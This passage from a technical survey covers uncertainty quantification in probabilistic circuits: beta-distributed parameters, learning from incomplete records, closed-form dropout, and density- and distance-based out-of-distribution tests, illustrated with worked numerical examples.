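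The speed advantage depends on the implementation. Verreet and colleagues' system, BetaProbLog, runs all the samples in parallel on a graphics processor. On the three nine-variable networks, evaluation took 0.002 to 0.003 seconds with either 10 or 10,000 samples, while the independence-based method took 0.7 to 1.0 seconds. Verreet and colleagues did not time the covariance-aware version, and part of the gap comes from the hardware. But on a network with more than 10,000 parameters, BetaProbLog still needed less than a second per evaluation, after about ten seconds to build the circuit. If a graphics processor is available, sampling is probably the better choice for wide posteriors, because it also captures peaks and skew.

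In Verreet and colleagues' accuracy tests, however, BetaProbLog's predicted errors were too small. On the tree with 10 data points, the actual error was 0.144, while the predicted error with 1,000 samples was 0.103. The difference remained with more samples, probably because they built the beta distributions from raw counts without adding a prior, which makes the distributions too narrow when counts are small.

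### Memory and missing records

The covariance matrix has one row and one column for each node, so a circuit with 100,000 nodes would need ten billion entries, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Cerutti and colleagues note that a program can discard a node's covariances once it has computed all the node's parents, but they don't work out the details. For a single query on a circuit with independent leaves, the chain rule makes the matrix unnecessary. A backward pass gives the derivative of the answer with respect to every leaf, and these derivatives and the leaf variances are enough to compute the answer's variance.

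The method also assumes binary variables, a known circuit and complete training records. Replacing the beta with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each outcome, allows variables with more than two values. *SOLBP* (2022) uses Dirichlet distributions and the same first-order approximation to pass means and covariances through Bayesian networks.

Complete records are a stronger assumption. Suppose the alarm sounded one night and nobody recorded why. If a burglary caused it, the posterior should be Beta(3, 18) for burglary and Beta(2, 8) for earthquake. If an earthquake alone caused it, the posterior should be Beta(2, 19) for burglary and Beta(3, 8) for earthquake. The correct posterior is a mixture of these two cases, with weights 0.36 and 0.64.

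The mixture differs from complete data in two ways. The probabilities of burglary and earthquake have a negative covariance, −0.0008, because the more likely it is that one caused the alarm, the less likely it is that the other did. The strength of the burglary estimate also falls from 20 to 18.8, so an ambiguous record can leave an observer less sure than before.

Exact mixtures soon become unmanageable because the number of components can grow exponentially with the number of sum nodes. After each record, online Bayesian moment matching (Rashwan, Zhao and Poupart, 2016) replaces the mixture with a single product of Dirichlet distributions that has the same means and, as nearly as possible, the same variances. In the example, the distribution for burglary becomes Beta(2.11, 16.71). This step discards the covariance because a product of distributions cannot represent it.

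Hougen, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) measured how much this hurts performance in *Uncertain Bayesian Networks*. Their main alternative finds the best-fitting probabilities with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filling in missing values and re-estimating the probabilities. It then derives a full covariance matrix from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine each parameter. The inference algorithm of Cerutti and colleagues needs no change to use such a matrix at the leaves.

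Hougen and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of nine three-valued variables, with 120 records each, and hid entries at random. They scored each method by the average gap between the stated confidence of its intervals and the share of those intervals that contained the true value.

| Share of entries visible | Moment matching | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| 50 percent | 0.008 | 0.010 |
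| 90 percent | 0.002 | 0.004 |

With half or more of the entries visible, moment matching was slightly more accurate, and at 50 percent it took about a third of the time. A second experiment used 20 complete records and 100 that showed only the variables at the bottom of the network. Hiding the causes made the parameters strongly dependent, and moment matching produced intervals that were too narrow, while the Fisher method did not. Which entries are missing can therefore matter more than how many are missing. Real records often resemble those in the second experiment. For example, a hospital may log every symptom but confirm the disease in only a few patients.

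BetaProbLog can learn from partial records too, by adjusting the beta parameters to reduce a chosen loss. But after each step it rescales every beta so that its parameters add up to the number of data points. A leaf informed by only three of a thousand records then receives the same strength as one informed by all thousand. The learned means may be good, but the strengths cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Evidential Reasoning and Learning*, Cerutti, Kaplan and Şensoy describe learning from partial data as the most challenging and least developed part of the field.

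### Learning the circuit as well

In the burglary circuit, each sum node corresponds to a variable that someone could record. In sum-product networks learned from data, a sum node usually represents a hidden grouping, such as two unnamed types of customer. No record shows which branch a data point belongs to, so every record is incomplete.

*Bayesian Learning of Sum-Product Networks* (Trapp, Peharz et al., 2019) handles this with Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn while holding the others fixed. If the sampler assigns 30 data points to the first of two branches and 70 to the second, a flat prior on the first branch's weight becomes Beta(31, 71). The sampler draws a weight from this distribution, updates the leaves in the same way and then reassigns the data points. Missing entries need no special treatment, because the circuit can sum them out.

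The sampler also redraws the structure of the circuit. Trapp and colleagues fix the general layout of sums and products but infer from the data which variables each node covers, subject to smoothness and decomposability. Each sample is a complete circuit on which queries can be computed exactly. The spread of answers across samples therefore includes uncertainty about the structure. Cerutti and colleagues leave out this uncertainty because they take the circuit as given.

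Trapp and colleagues report that their networks often assign higher probability to test data than networks built by greedy methods. That probability depends on the averaged prediction, so it doesn't show whether the spread around the average is the right size. The coverage tests on simulated networks check the spread more directly, but they used much smaller models.

Sampling whole circuits is also slow, because earlier samplers evaluated the entire graph for every data point in every round. *Top-Down Bayesian Posterior Sampling for Sum-Product Networks* (Yokoi and Sato, 2024) integrates out the weights and leaf parameters, so that only the branch assignments remain to be sampled. Its sampler proposes a path from the root downward, visits only the nodes on that path, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. In tests on more than 20 datasets, it was tens to more than a hundred times faster.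 When someone queries the network, the program can still draw the weights and leaf parameters from their posteriors to make predictions.

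## Dropout computed in closed form in a circuit

A circuit trained on photographs can have more than a million parameters, and its sum nodes usually represent hidden groupings, so there are no simple counts from which to build beta distributions. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) instead kept the trained parameters and calculated how much the output would vary if branches of the circuit dropped out at random.

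Researchers had generally assumed that circuits would avoid the overconfidence of neural networks because their inference is exact. To test this, Ventola and colleagues trained a circuit to recognise digits in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and flagged every image whose predictive entropy exceeded a threshold. At a threshold that left 95 percent of the house numbers unflagged, they flagged only 24 percent of the images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes, and the circuit treated the rest as digits.

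Exact inference doesn't prevent this, because Bayes' rule compares the classes only with each other. Suppose a picture of a bedroom has a likelihood of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ under "3" and 10⁻⁹⁰⁵ under every other digit. Both likelihoods are tiny, but with equal class priors the circuit gives "3" a probability above 0.9999.

### Switching branches off

Dropout began as a training technique that randomly disables units of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the resulting random networks as samples from an approximate posterior. Monte Carlo dropout therefore continues to disable random units at prediction time and measures the spread of repeated predictions, each of which requires a separate pass through the network.

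Ventola and colleagues place the switches at the sum nodes of a circuit. Each input Nᵢ of a sum, with weight wᵢ, gets a switch δᵢ that equals 1 with keep probability k and 0 otherwise:

S = Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ Nᵢ

The switches are independent coin tosses, so algebra can replace the sampling. Ventola and colleagues call the result tractable dropout inference. For a sum node,

E[S] = k Σᵢ wᵢ E[Nᵢ]

Var(S) = k Σᵢ wᵢ² (Var(Nᵢ) + (1 − k) E[Nᵢ]²) + k² Σ wᵢ wⱼ Cov(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

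where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different inputs. Leaves have no switches. Their mean is their ordinary value and their variance is zero, so all the variance in the circuit originates in the term with 1 − k.

A sum node with weights 0.5 and 0.5, child values 0.8 and 0.2, and a keep probability of 0.9 has four possible dropout outcomes, since each of its two children is either kept or dropped.

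| Branches kept | Probability | Value of the node |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Only the 0.8 branch | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Only the 0.2 branch | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 |

The mean is 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.45. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.04) = 0.0153, so the standard deviation is 0.12. Averaging over the four rows gives the same mean and variance.

### Products and shared nodes

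Because of decomposability, the inputs of a product share no switches and vary independently. The formulas are then exact:

E[P] = Πᵢ E[Nᵢ]

Var(P) = Πᵢ (Var(Nᵢ) + E[Nᵢ]²) − Πᵢ E[Nᵢ]²

Multiplying two independent nodes like the one above gives a mean of 0.2025 and a variance of 0.0064. The standard deviation rises from 27 to 40 percent of the mean, so the relative spread can grow quickly up a deep circuit.

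Covariances are harder, as they were for beta distributions. Between two different sum nodes A and B, the covariance is a weighted sum over their inputs:

Cov(A, B) = k² Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢᴬ wⱼᴮ Cov(Nᵢᴬ, Nⱼᴮ)

When two products share nodes deeper in the graph, their covariance has no general closed form. Ventola and colleagues offer three ways to work around this.

Sometimes the structure of the circuit settles the matter. In a tree, no two products share a node below them, so the covariance is zero, and several common learning algorithms build trees. In the random tensorised networks (RAT-SPNs) of the experiments, every product joins a node L over one part of the variables to a node R over the rest. For two such products P and P′,

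Cov(P, P′) = Cov(L, L′) E[R] E[R′] + Cov(R, R′) E[L] E[L′] + Cov(L, L′) Cov(R, R′)

If the circuit's structure can't be used to simplify the covariance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality still bounds it between plus and minus √(Var(P) Var(P′)). The option that requires the least computation is to treat each parent as if it had its own copy of a shared node, which sets the covariance to zero. This reduces the computation at a sum from quadratic to linear in the number of its inputs.

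Ignoring a shared node can make the computed variance too low. Suppose two products each multiply the node from the table by a leaf of value 1, and a parent sum gives each product a weight of 0.5. The parent's true variance is 0.0222, but ignoring the shared node gives 0.0160, which is more than a quarter too low. The Cauchy-Schwarz bounds give a range from 0.0098 to 0.0222. The true variance equals the upper bound because the two products are always equal.

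### From likelihoods to class probabilities

A circuit used as a classifier has one root per class. The root Sᵢ gives the likelihood of the image under class i, and with class priors cᵢ the probability of that class is A/B, where A = cᵢSᵢ and B is the sum of cⱼSⱼ over all classes. Dropout makes both A and B random. Ventola and colleagues approximate the ratio with a Taylor expansion:

E[A/B] ≈ E[A]/E[B] − Cov(A, B)/E[B]² + Var(B) E[A]/E[B]³

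Var(A/B) ≈ (E[A]/E[B])² × (Var(A)/E[A]² − 2 Cov(A, B)/(E[A] E[B]) + Var(B)/E[B]²)

These formulas already contain the covariance of A and B, although the paper describes them as assuming that A and B are independent and derives a longer expansion in an appendix.

In a two-class example, one class root is the sum node from the table, and the other has the same shape, with child values of 0.08 and 0.02. With equal priors and no dropout, the first class has probability 0.909. Dropout scales both means by 0.9, which cancels in the ratio, so only the two correction terms can change the prediction. They lower it to 0.904, with a standard deviation of 0.032.

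Enumerating all sixteen combinations of switches gives a mean of 0.887 and a standard deviation of 0.113, excluding the one case in ten thousand where both roots are zero and the ratio is undefined. The approximation therefore gives less than a third of the true spread. Roots with only two branches are a harsh test, since a sum with hundreds of comparable inputs barely changes when it loses one. Still, the term "closed form" is more accurate for the node values than for the class probabilities.

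### House numbers against other photographs

In their main experiment, Ventola and colleagues used a circuit with 1.65 million edges and 1.83 million parameters, trained on SVHN. Each branch had a 10 percent chance of being dropped. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and CINIC, which show objects and animals, and from LSUN. They plotted the share of unfamiliar images that the model flagged at each entropy threshold and summarised the curve by the area under it. They also ran sampled dropout, with 100 passes per image, in the same circuit and in two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) and LeNet (a small convolutional one).

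| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit, closed-form dropout | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit, sampled dropout | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Perceptron | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Perceptron, sampled dropout | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet, sampled dropout | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

Closed-form dropout more than doubled the circuit's score on all three datasets. The score is the area under a curve, which equals the average entropy of the unfamiliar images, with each image's entropy capped at the highest threshold, as a percentage of that threshold. It is not an AUROC, and a useless model that gave all ten digits equal probability on every image, familiar or not, would score 100.

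The improvement therefore counts only if entropy stays low on house numbers, which it largely did in the LSUN comparison. The plain circuit separated the two datasets best at a threshold of 0.05, where it wrongly flagged 28.7 percent of house numbers and missed 21.8 percent of LSUN scenes. With closed-form dropout and a threshold of 0.6, the two error rates were 13.2 and 10.2 percent. The average of the two rates fell from about 25 percent to about 12. This is good evidence that the method does more than raise entropy everywhere, although LSUN was the dataset on which it scored highest.

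Sampled dropout in the same circuit scored three to four points higher than the closed form. The closed form's approximations are a more likely cause than sampling noise, because random errors on single images should mostly average out over a whole dataset.

The perceptron with sampled dropout clearly beat the closed-form circuit on CIFAR-100 and CINIC and came within two points of it on LSUN. These scores leave out the perceptron's false alarms on house numbers, so they don't show that it was the better detector. But they also don't support the idea that circuits are inherently better at detecting unfamiliar images. Even without dropout, the perceptron scored nearly twice as high as the plain circuit.

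### Rotated and corrupted digits

Ventola and colleagues also tested gradual changes by training a circuit on upright handwritten digits from MNIST and rotating the test digits in steps of 5 degrees, up to 90, with a drop rate of 20 percent. Entropy began to rise at smaller rotations with closed-form dropout than without it, and it rose further, while accuracy stayed the same. The standard deviation of the class probabilities also rose. However, entropy reached only roughly 0.2, far below the maximum for ten classes, so a threshold suited to the house-number experiment would have missed most of the rotated digits.

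For the last test, they applied 15 kinds of corruption to the house numbers, including frost, noise and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. Entropy mostly rose with severity, and it rose more with dropout. Dropout usually left accuracy the same as the plain circuit's, but improved it under Gaussian noise and elastic distortion.

Zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression were exceptions. Even severe versions hardly raised the entropy, but they hardly reduced accuracy either. That is desirable if the entropy is meant to show when to distrust a prediction, but not if it is meant to detect any change in the camera.

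### What the entropy score measures

All the detection scores in the table use predictive entropy, which includes aleatory uncertainty, so a smudged house number that could be a 1 or a 7 also scores high. Ventola and colleagues concede that predictive entropy may not be the best measure and leave better ones to future work. They also plot the standard deviation of the class probabilities, which is closer to a measure of epistemic uncertainty and is higher on unfamiliar images, but the table doesn't include it.

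In the two-class example, the predictive entropy is 0.456 bits, while the variance-based approximation to mutual information introduced earlier is 0.009 bits. Based on the method's own variance, 98 percent of the entropy is aleatory. Without dropout, the entropy would have been 0.440 bits, so an entropy threshold would treat the predictions with and without dropout almost identically.

Comparing the circuit with and without dropout is still informative, because any difference comes from the dropout. The comparison shows that dropout adds useful information to the score, but not that the circuit can distinguish an ambiguous digit from an unfamiliar object, since none of the experiments compared those two kinds of input.

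### A spread that need not shrink with data

The more serious objection is that the variance formula for a sum node contains the weights, the child values and the keep probability, but not the number of training examples. Suppose we could observe each record's branch, and the weight w of the 0.8 branch had a beta posterior with a flat prior. The node's value would be 0.2 + 0.6w, with variance 0.36 × Var(w).

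| Records, split evenly | Variance from the uncertain weight | Variance from dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0153 |
| 98 | 0.0009 | 0.0153 |
| 9,998 | 0.000009 | 0.0153 |

Dropout underestimates the uncertainty by about half with no data, but overestimates it by a factor of 17 with 98 records and by a factor of more than 1,000 with 9,998. It would also give a variance of 0.011 if both branches had a value of 0.5, even though the weight between them would then make no difference to the answer.

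Osband raised this objection to dropout in neural networks in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected one of its derivations and kept its conclusion. They prove that duplicating every example in a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average loss, which the duplicates don't alter, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. They admit the proof is somewhat contrived, since real data seldom contain exact copies. But a hundred similar records should also reduce a model's uncertainty more than one does, and ordinary dropout doesn't guarantee this.

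Their simplest example is a linear model that estimates an average by adding up d units, each kept with probability k. Its standard deviation divided by its mean is

√((1 − k) / (k d))

A sum node with d equally weighted branches of equal value obeys the same formula. The formula has no term for the amount of data or the noise in the data.

Osband and colleagues then show how this affects decisions, using one slot machine that pays out half the time and another that pays out slightly more often. A player who chooses by drawing a random dropout prediction for each machine will keep picking the worse one at some minimum rate forever, because every unit for the better machine always has a chance of being switched off at once. The player's expected losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of plays, whereas with a more reasonable posterior they grow only logarithmically.

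Another complaint about dropout in networks, from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), is that individual samples are very spiky and don't look like samples from any sensible posterior. The closed form gives only means and variances, so a user of the circuit would never see such samples.

The usual reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as *Concrete Dropout* does for neural networks. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it doesn't guarantee how quickly or closely the result approaches exact Bayesian inference. In the sum node above, the drop rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent to match the posterior after 98 records. One rate for the whole circuit could not match every node, since some branches are learned from thousands of records and others from a handful. Ventola and colleagues leave the rate for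 the user to choose, and they listed its influence as an open question in their conference talk.

The formula for the linear model may partly explain why the method still detects unfamiliar images. With a keep probability of 0.9, a node whose value comes equally from 100 branches has a standard deviation of 3 percent of its mean, compared with 33 percent when almost all the value comes from one branch. The leaves in these circuits are Gaussian, and their values differ by enormous factors far from the training data, so a single branch probably dominates most sums. Dropout would then produce a larger standard deviation relative to the mean because the prediction depends on very few branches. This can be a useful warning sign, even though it doesn't measure how much data the circuit has seen.

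### The case for using it

The method can still be useful for detection despite the objection about data, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank. The objection matters much more to someone deciding whether to collect more examples, because they may never be able to tell from the variance that they have enough.

The method is practical because it works on an already trained circuit without changing its parameters, and it needs one pass where sampling needs a hundred. That pass takes linear time for trees and at most quadratic time in general. A review of circuits in ICLR Blogposts calls the estimates theoretically sound and free of sampling noise. "Theoretically sound" is fair for the algebra inside the circuit, which gives exact moments wherever the covariances are exact, but those moments describe the effect of noise that the user added.

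The propagation rules don't depend on dropout. Ventola and colleagues point out that leaves could start with a nonzero variance to carry prior knowledge about uncertainty. Variances based on counts would shrink as data accumulate, as in the method of Cerutti and colleagues, but the variance from the switches would remain.

Later work on circuits has used the method mainly as a baseline. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapted it to batches of 1,000 tabular records. The adapted method detected 78.5 percent of the shifted batches, compared with 77.4 percent for the circuit's ordinary likelihood.

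## Testing data against the densities inside a circuit

A circuit classifier discards the density of its input, which could serve as a warning. The bedroom picture's likelihoods were tiny under every digit, but only their ratios affected the result of Bayes' rule. The picture's density is the average of those likelihoods, weighted by the class priors, and the circuit computes it exactly. The review in ICLR Blogposts lists anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection as uses for this density. The natural rule is to refuse any input whose density falls below a cutoff, as Bishop proposed in 1994.

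### Why unfamiliar data can have high density

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on Glow, a neural model that also computes exact densities. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it images of house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so Glow gave the unfamiliar images a log density about 3,300 bits higher on average.

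A Glow trained on clothing also gave higher density to handwritten digits (1.833 bits) than to clothing (2.958 bits), and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for using low density to detect unfamiliar data on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Flagging high densities instead would not work in general, because a Glow trained on SVHN's house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower density. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes the effect as strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

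A small circuit shows how this can happen. Take a product node over 100 coin flips, where each leaf gives heads probability 0.9. The most probable string is 100 heads, with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A particular string with 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such strings, and together they have probability 0.13. The circuit will therefore almost never generate its most probable string. If someone swaps in a coin with two heads, it will produce that string every time. The string has a higher likelihood than nearly every familiar string, so a low-density cutoff never flags it.

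Continuous data behave similarly. In a Gaussian with d independent dimensions of unit variance, density peaks at the centre, but samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. Recording x² instead gives a density of 1/(2x), which is 50 at x = 0.01 and 0.5 at x = 1, so a low-density cutoff would now flag the largest values. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2021 showing that even a perfect model can fail for this reason. The problem affects circuits with Gaussian leaves but not circuits over discrete variables, because relabeling discrete values doesn't change their probabilities.

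### Typicality

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. An outcome is typical if −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy. In the coin circuit the entropy is 46.9 bits. A string with 10 tails matches this exactly, while 100 heads has only 15.2 bits and is clearly atypical.

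Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if that average is too far from the training average. The threshold comes from resampling held-out familiar data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of house-number batches containing two images and all of those containing ten. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of familiar batches.

The test fails when familiar and unfamiliar data have the same average likelihood. A PixelCNN (a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel) trained on images of clothing gave almost the same likelihoods to clothing as to NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Even with 25 images per batch, the test flagged only 1 percent of the letter batches. With the coin circuit, the test would also miss a rigged machine that always produces ten tails followed by ninety heads, because each of its strings has a negative log-likelihood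 of 46.9 bits, the same as the average for the circuit's own strings.

Low density is more useful on tables than on images. Kim and colleagues tested it on 47 tabular datasets with a normalizing flow (the family of models that includes Glow), and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the best of 14 methods. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. They found no clear case of the paradox, but they count a failure only if most rival detectors do clearly better. They did not count the yeast dataset, where the AUROC was below 0.5, because most rivals also scored below 0.5. For images, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues made likelihood competitive by computing it on a pretrained network's features instead of pixels (*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, 2025).

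### Comparing many nodes instead of one

The rigged machine goes undetected because the density at the root merges evidence from all 100 flips into one number. To compute that number, the circuit first computes a likelihood at every node below the root. In August 2026, Bhumika K and colleagues used these likelihoods in a test they call the Hierarchical Likelihood Distance.

For each record, the test stores the likelihoods at a chosen set of nodes as a vector. It averages the vectors over a batch of T records and measures the Euclidean distance Δ between this average and the average the circuit predicts.

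In the coin circuit, take the 100 leaves as the chosen nodes. A leaf has likelihood 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, so its predicted average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On the rigged machine, the first ten leaves always have likelihood 0.1 and the other ninety 0.9, so

Δ = √(10 × 0.72² + 90 × 0.08²) = 2.4

Familiar batches also differ from the prediction, by chance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the node likelihoods under the circuit, the average of Δ² for a familiar batch is tr(Σ)/T, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The test rejects a batch when Δ exceeds

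τ = √( tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) × √(2 tr(Σ²)) )

with z = 1.645 for a target of 5 percent false alarms. Each coin leaf has variance 0.0576, so tr(Σ) is 5.76 and tr(Σ²) is 0.332. The threshold is 2.66 for one string and 1.88 for two. The test therefore accepts a single string from the rigged machine and rejects a pair. This is sensible, because one string with ten tails is an ordinary result, while two with tails in the same ten places are not.

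The formula treats Δ² as normally distributed, which works best when the covariance is not dominated by a few directions. The false-alarm rate was between 5.9 and 6.7 percent on batches drawn from the tabular circuits themselves.

### Why the mean and covariance are exact

Most detectors estimate a familiar average from held-out data or from samples. A circuit can compute it, as the burglar alarm shows. The node called "inner" covers earthquakes and calls on nights without a burglary:

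inner = 0.2 × E₁ × C(0.7) + 0.8 × E₀ × C₀

To find its average likelihood over all nights, first sum burglary out of the root, which leaves 0.1 × E(0.2) × C(0.7) + 0.9 × inner. Then multiply this by inner and sum over earthquakes and calls. Each product pairs an earthquake factor with an earthquake factor and a call factor with a call factor, so the sums run over one variable at a time:

0.1 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3) + 0.9 × (0.2² × 0.58 + 0.8²) = 0.618

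The 0.58 is 0.7² + 0.3², the sum of C(0.7) squared, and the 0.3 is the sum of C(0.7) × C₀.

The factors pair up because every product in the circuit divides its variables according to the same tree, a property called structured decomposability. If one product separated earthquakes from calls and burglaries while another separated calls from earthquakes and burglaries, the factors would overlap, and the sum could not be split this way.

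Each covariance requires the average product of two nodes' likelihoods, which is computed by multiplying the root circuit by the two nodes' circuits. The shared tree guarantees that two nodes cover the same variables, separate variables, or one a subset of the other's, so the factors can still be matched. For a circuit with N nodes, the work grows in the worst case with N² for each mean and N³ for each covariance. The means and covariances are computed only once, after training, but the method is still more practical for small circuits. The circuit for the Adult census dataset had 81 leaves and sum nodes.

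### Results on tables and digits

Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on one class of a dataset and used another class as the unfamiliar data. They ran 500 trials for each batch size, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The rival methods compared the test batch with an equally large sample from the circuit. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, is a kernel test that compares the records directly by their similarity. The others compared average root likelihood, typicality or dropout uncertainty. The root-likelihood test was two-sided, so it could also flag densities that were too high.

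The averages over five tabular datasets, in percent, are:

| Method | Detected, T = 1 | Detected, T = 10 | Detected, T = 100 | False alarms, T = 100 | False alarms, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical distance | 4.0 | 71.6 | 98.7 | 8.6 | 17.8 |
| Kernel test | 2.8 | 68.1 | 97.9 | 16.6 | 80.7 |
| Root likelihood | 9.0 | 27.6 | 54.2 | 7.0 | 44.6 |
| Typicality | 11.9 | 35.2 | 60.8 | 9.1 | 75.3 |
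| Closed-form dropout | 8.9 | 27.5 | 54.4 | 7.0 | 42.8 |

The false alarms in the table come from real held-out records. They rise with batch size because a larger batch reveals smaller errors in the circuit. The distance test works best at around 100 records, where it detects nearly everything with a false-alarm rate not far above the target. At 2,500 records, its false-alarm rate is 39 percent with a target of 1 percent.

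Some severe failures don't show up in the averages. On Connect-4, a dataset of board-game positions, the typicality test flagged every familiar batch of 1,000 records but only a third of the unfamiliar ones. The distance test flagged all the unfamiliar batches, but also 25 percent of the familiar ones.

On MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the distance test detected 99.7 percent of ten-image batches, compared with 96.2 percent for the kernel test, 94.4 for typicality, 90.6 for dropout and 90.5 for root likelihood. On single images, it detected 41.9 percent, compared with 62.4 for typicality, and only the kernel test did worse. At full resolution, its false-alarm rate on batches of 1,000 rose from 17.8 to 82.3 percent. The circuit had learned the full-resolution images poorly, and samples from it look fragmented. On ten-image batches at this resolution, the test still detected 99.6 percent,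 with a false-alarm rate of 6.6 percent.

The test can also indicate where a shift lies, because Δ² is a sum with one term per node. When a circuit trained on images of zeros was tested on eights, the largest terms came from nodes covering the centre of the image, where an eight has a stroke and a zero does not.

### Shifts that the averages miss

The contribution of the internal nodes is less clear. Bhumika K and colleagues write that they used leaves and sum nodes in the main experiments, but in their comparison of node types, this combination has a detection rate of only 36.9 percent on ten-record batches, about half the 71.6 percent in the main results. The gap is largest on Sensorless, a dataset of motor measurements, where the detection rate was 96.8 percent with leaves alone and 12.2 percent with leaves and sum nodes, compared with 97.8 percent in the main results. Leaves may therefore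 account for much of the method's success.

A leaf depends on only one variable, so its average cannot reveal a change in how variables occur together. Suppose a machine produces 100 heads nine times out of ten and 100 tails otherwise. Each flip still lands heads 90 percent of the time, so every leaf keeps its average of 0.82. A test on the leaves would flag only about a quarter of large batches, however large the batches are.

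Adding the root to the vector hardly changes this. The root's average likelihood rises ten-thousandfold, but only from 0.000000002 to 0.00002, which is negligible beside leaf values near 1. In general, nodes that cover many variables have tiny likelihoods and barely affect a Euclidean distance. Bhumika K and colleagues mention scaling as one possible reason adding product nodes did not improve detection.

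They also restrict the method to discrete variables, because node likelihoods then stay between 0 and 1. Densities of continuous variables have no upper limit, so a few extreme values could dominate the average.

### Testing a single input

Testing in batches suits a monitoring system that receives a thousand records an hour, but a doctor with one scan needs an answer about that scan. Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues presented a test for single inputs in *Membership Circuits*, at a July 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The test computes a p-value at each node and combines these from the leaves upward into one p-value at the root.

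A p-value is the probability, under the model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Using it avoids the basic error of a density cutoff, which is to accept data just because its likelihood is high. No string has a higher likelihood than 100 heads, but the probability of getting no tails is only 0.00003, which is strong evidence against the circuit.

Wittelsbach and colleagues describe their p-values as exact and report that the method can detect when a circuit has failed to capture its training data. That would address the main weakness of the distance test on full-size digits. But once the nodes are combined into one number, the result no longer shows which variables caused the alarm. Bhumika K and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

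### Rare inputs and uncertain parameters

None of these tests measures epistemic uncertainty. In the alarm circuit, a night with a burglary, an earthquake and no call has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, whether the circuit's parameters come from ten nights of records or ten thousand. The parameters are poorly known only in the first case. An unusual input, such as the overheated electronic component, can also have an obvious label.

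The distance test assumes that the circuit is correct, and its covariance Σ describes how records vary under that circuit. Σ does not shrink as training data accumulate, and it leaves out any error in the fitted parameters. This omission alone can cause false alarms. Suppose the coin circuit has the right structure, but its leaf probabilities are estimated from 2,659 strings, the size of the Sensorless training set. For an ordinary batch of 1,000 new strings, errors in those estimates raise the average of Δ² by 38 percent. The threshold is only 23 percent above the expected average, so the test would reject about three quarters of ordinary batches. Beta distributions on the leaves would record how uncertain each estimate is and could be used to raise the threshold accordingly, but the test uses only the fitted values.

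## Sets of probabilities in circuits and neural classifiers

Putting a beta distribution on a leaf requires choosing a prior. For a coin that nobody has flipped, the usual choice is the flat Beta(1, 1). Supporters of credal sets object that this prior is already a fairly definite opinion. It gives a 20 percent chance that q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a chance of exactly one third that the first two flips are both heads.

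Whether a distribution is flat also depends on how the forecaster describes the problem. Let r = q² be the chance of two heads in a row. Someone who knows nothing about the coin knows nothing about r either, and could just as well start with a flat distribution for r. The average of q, which is the forecast probability of heads on a single flip, would then be 2/3 instead of 1/2, without any new data.

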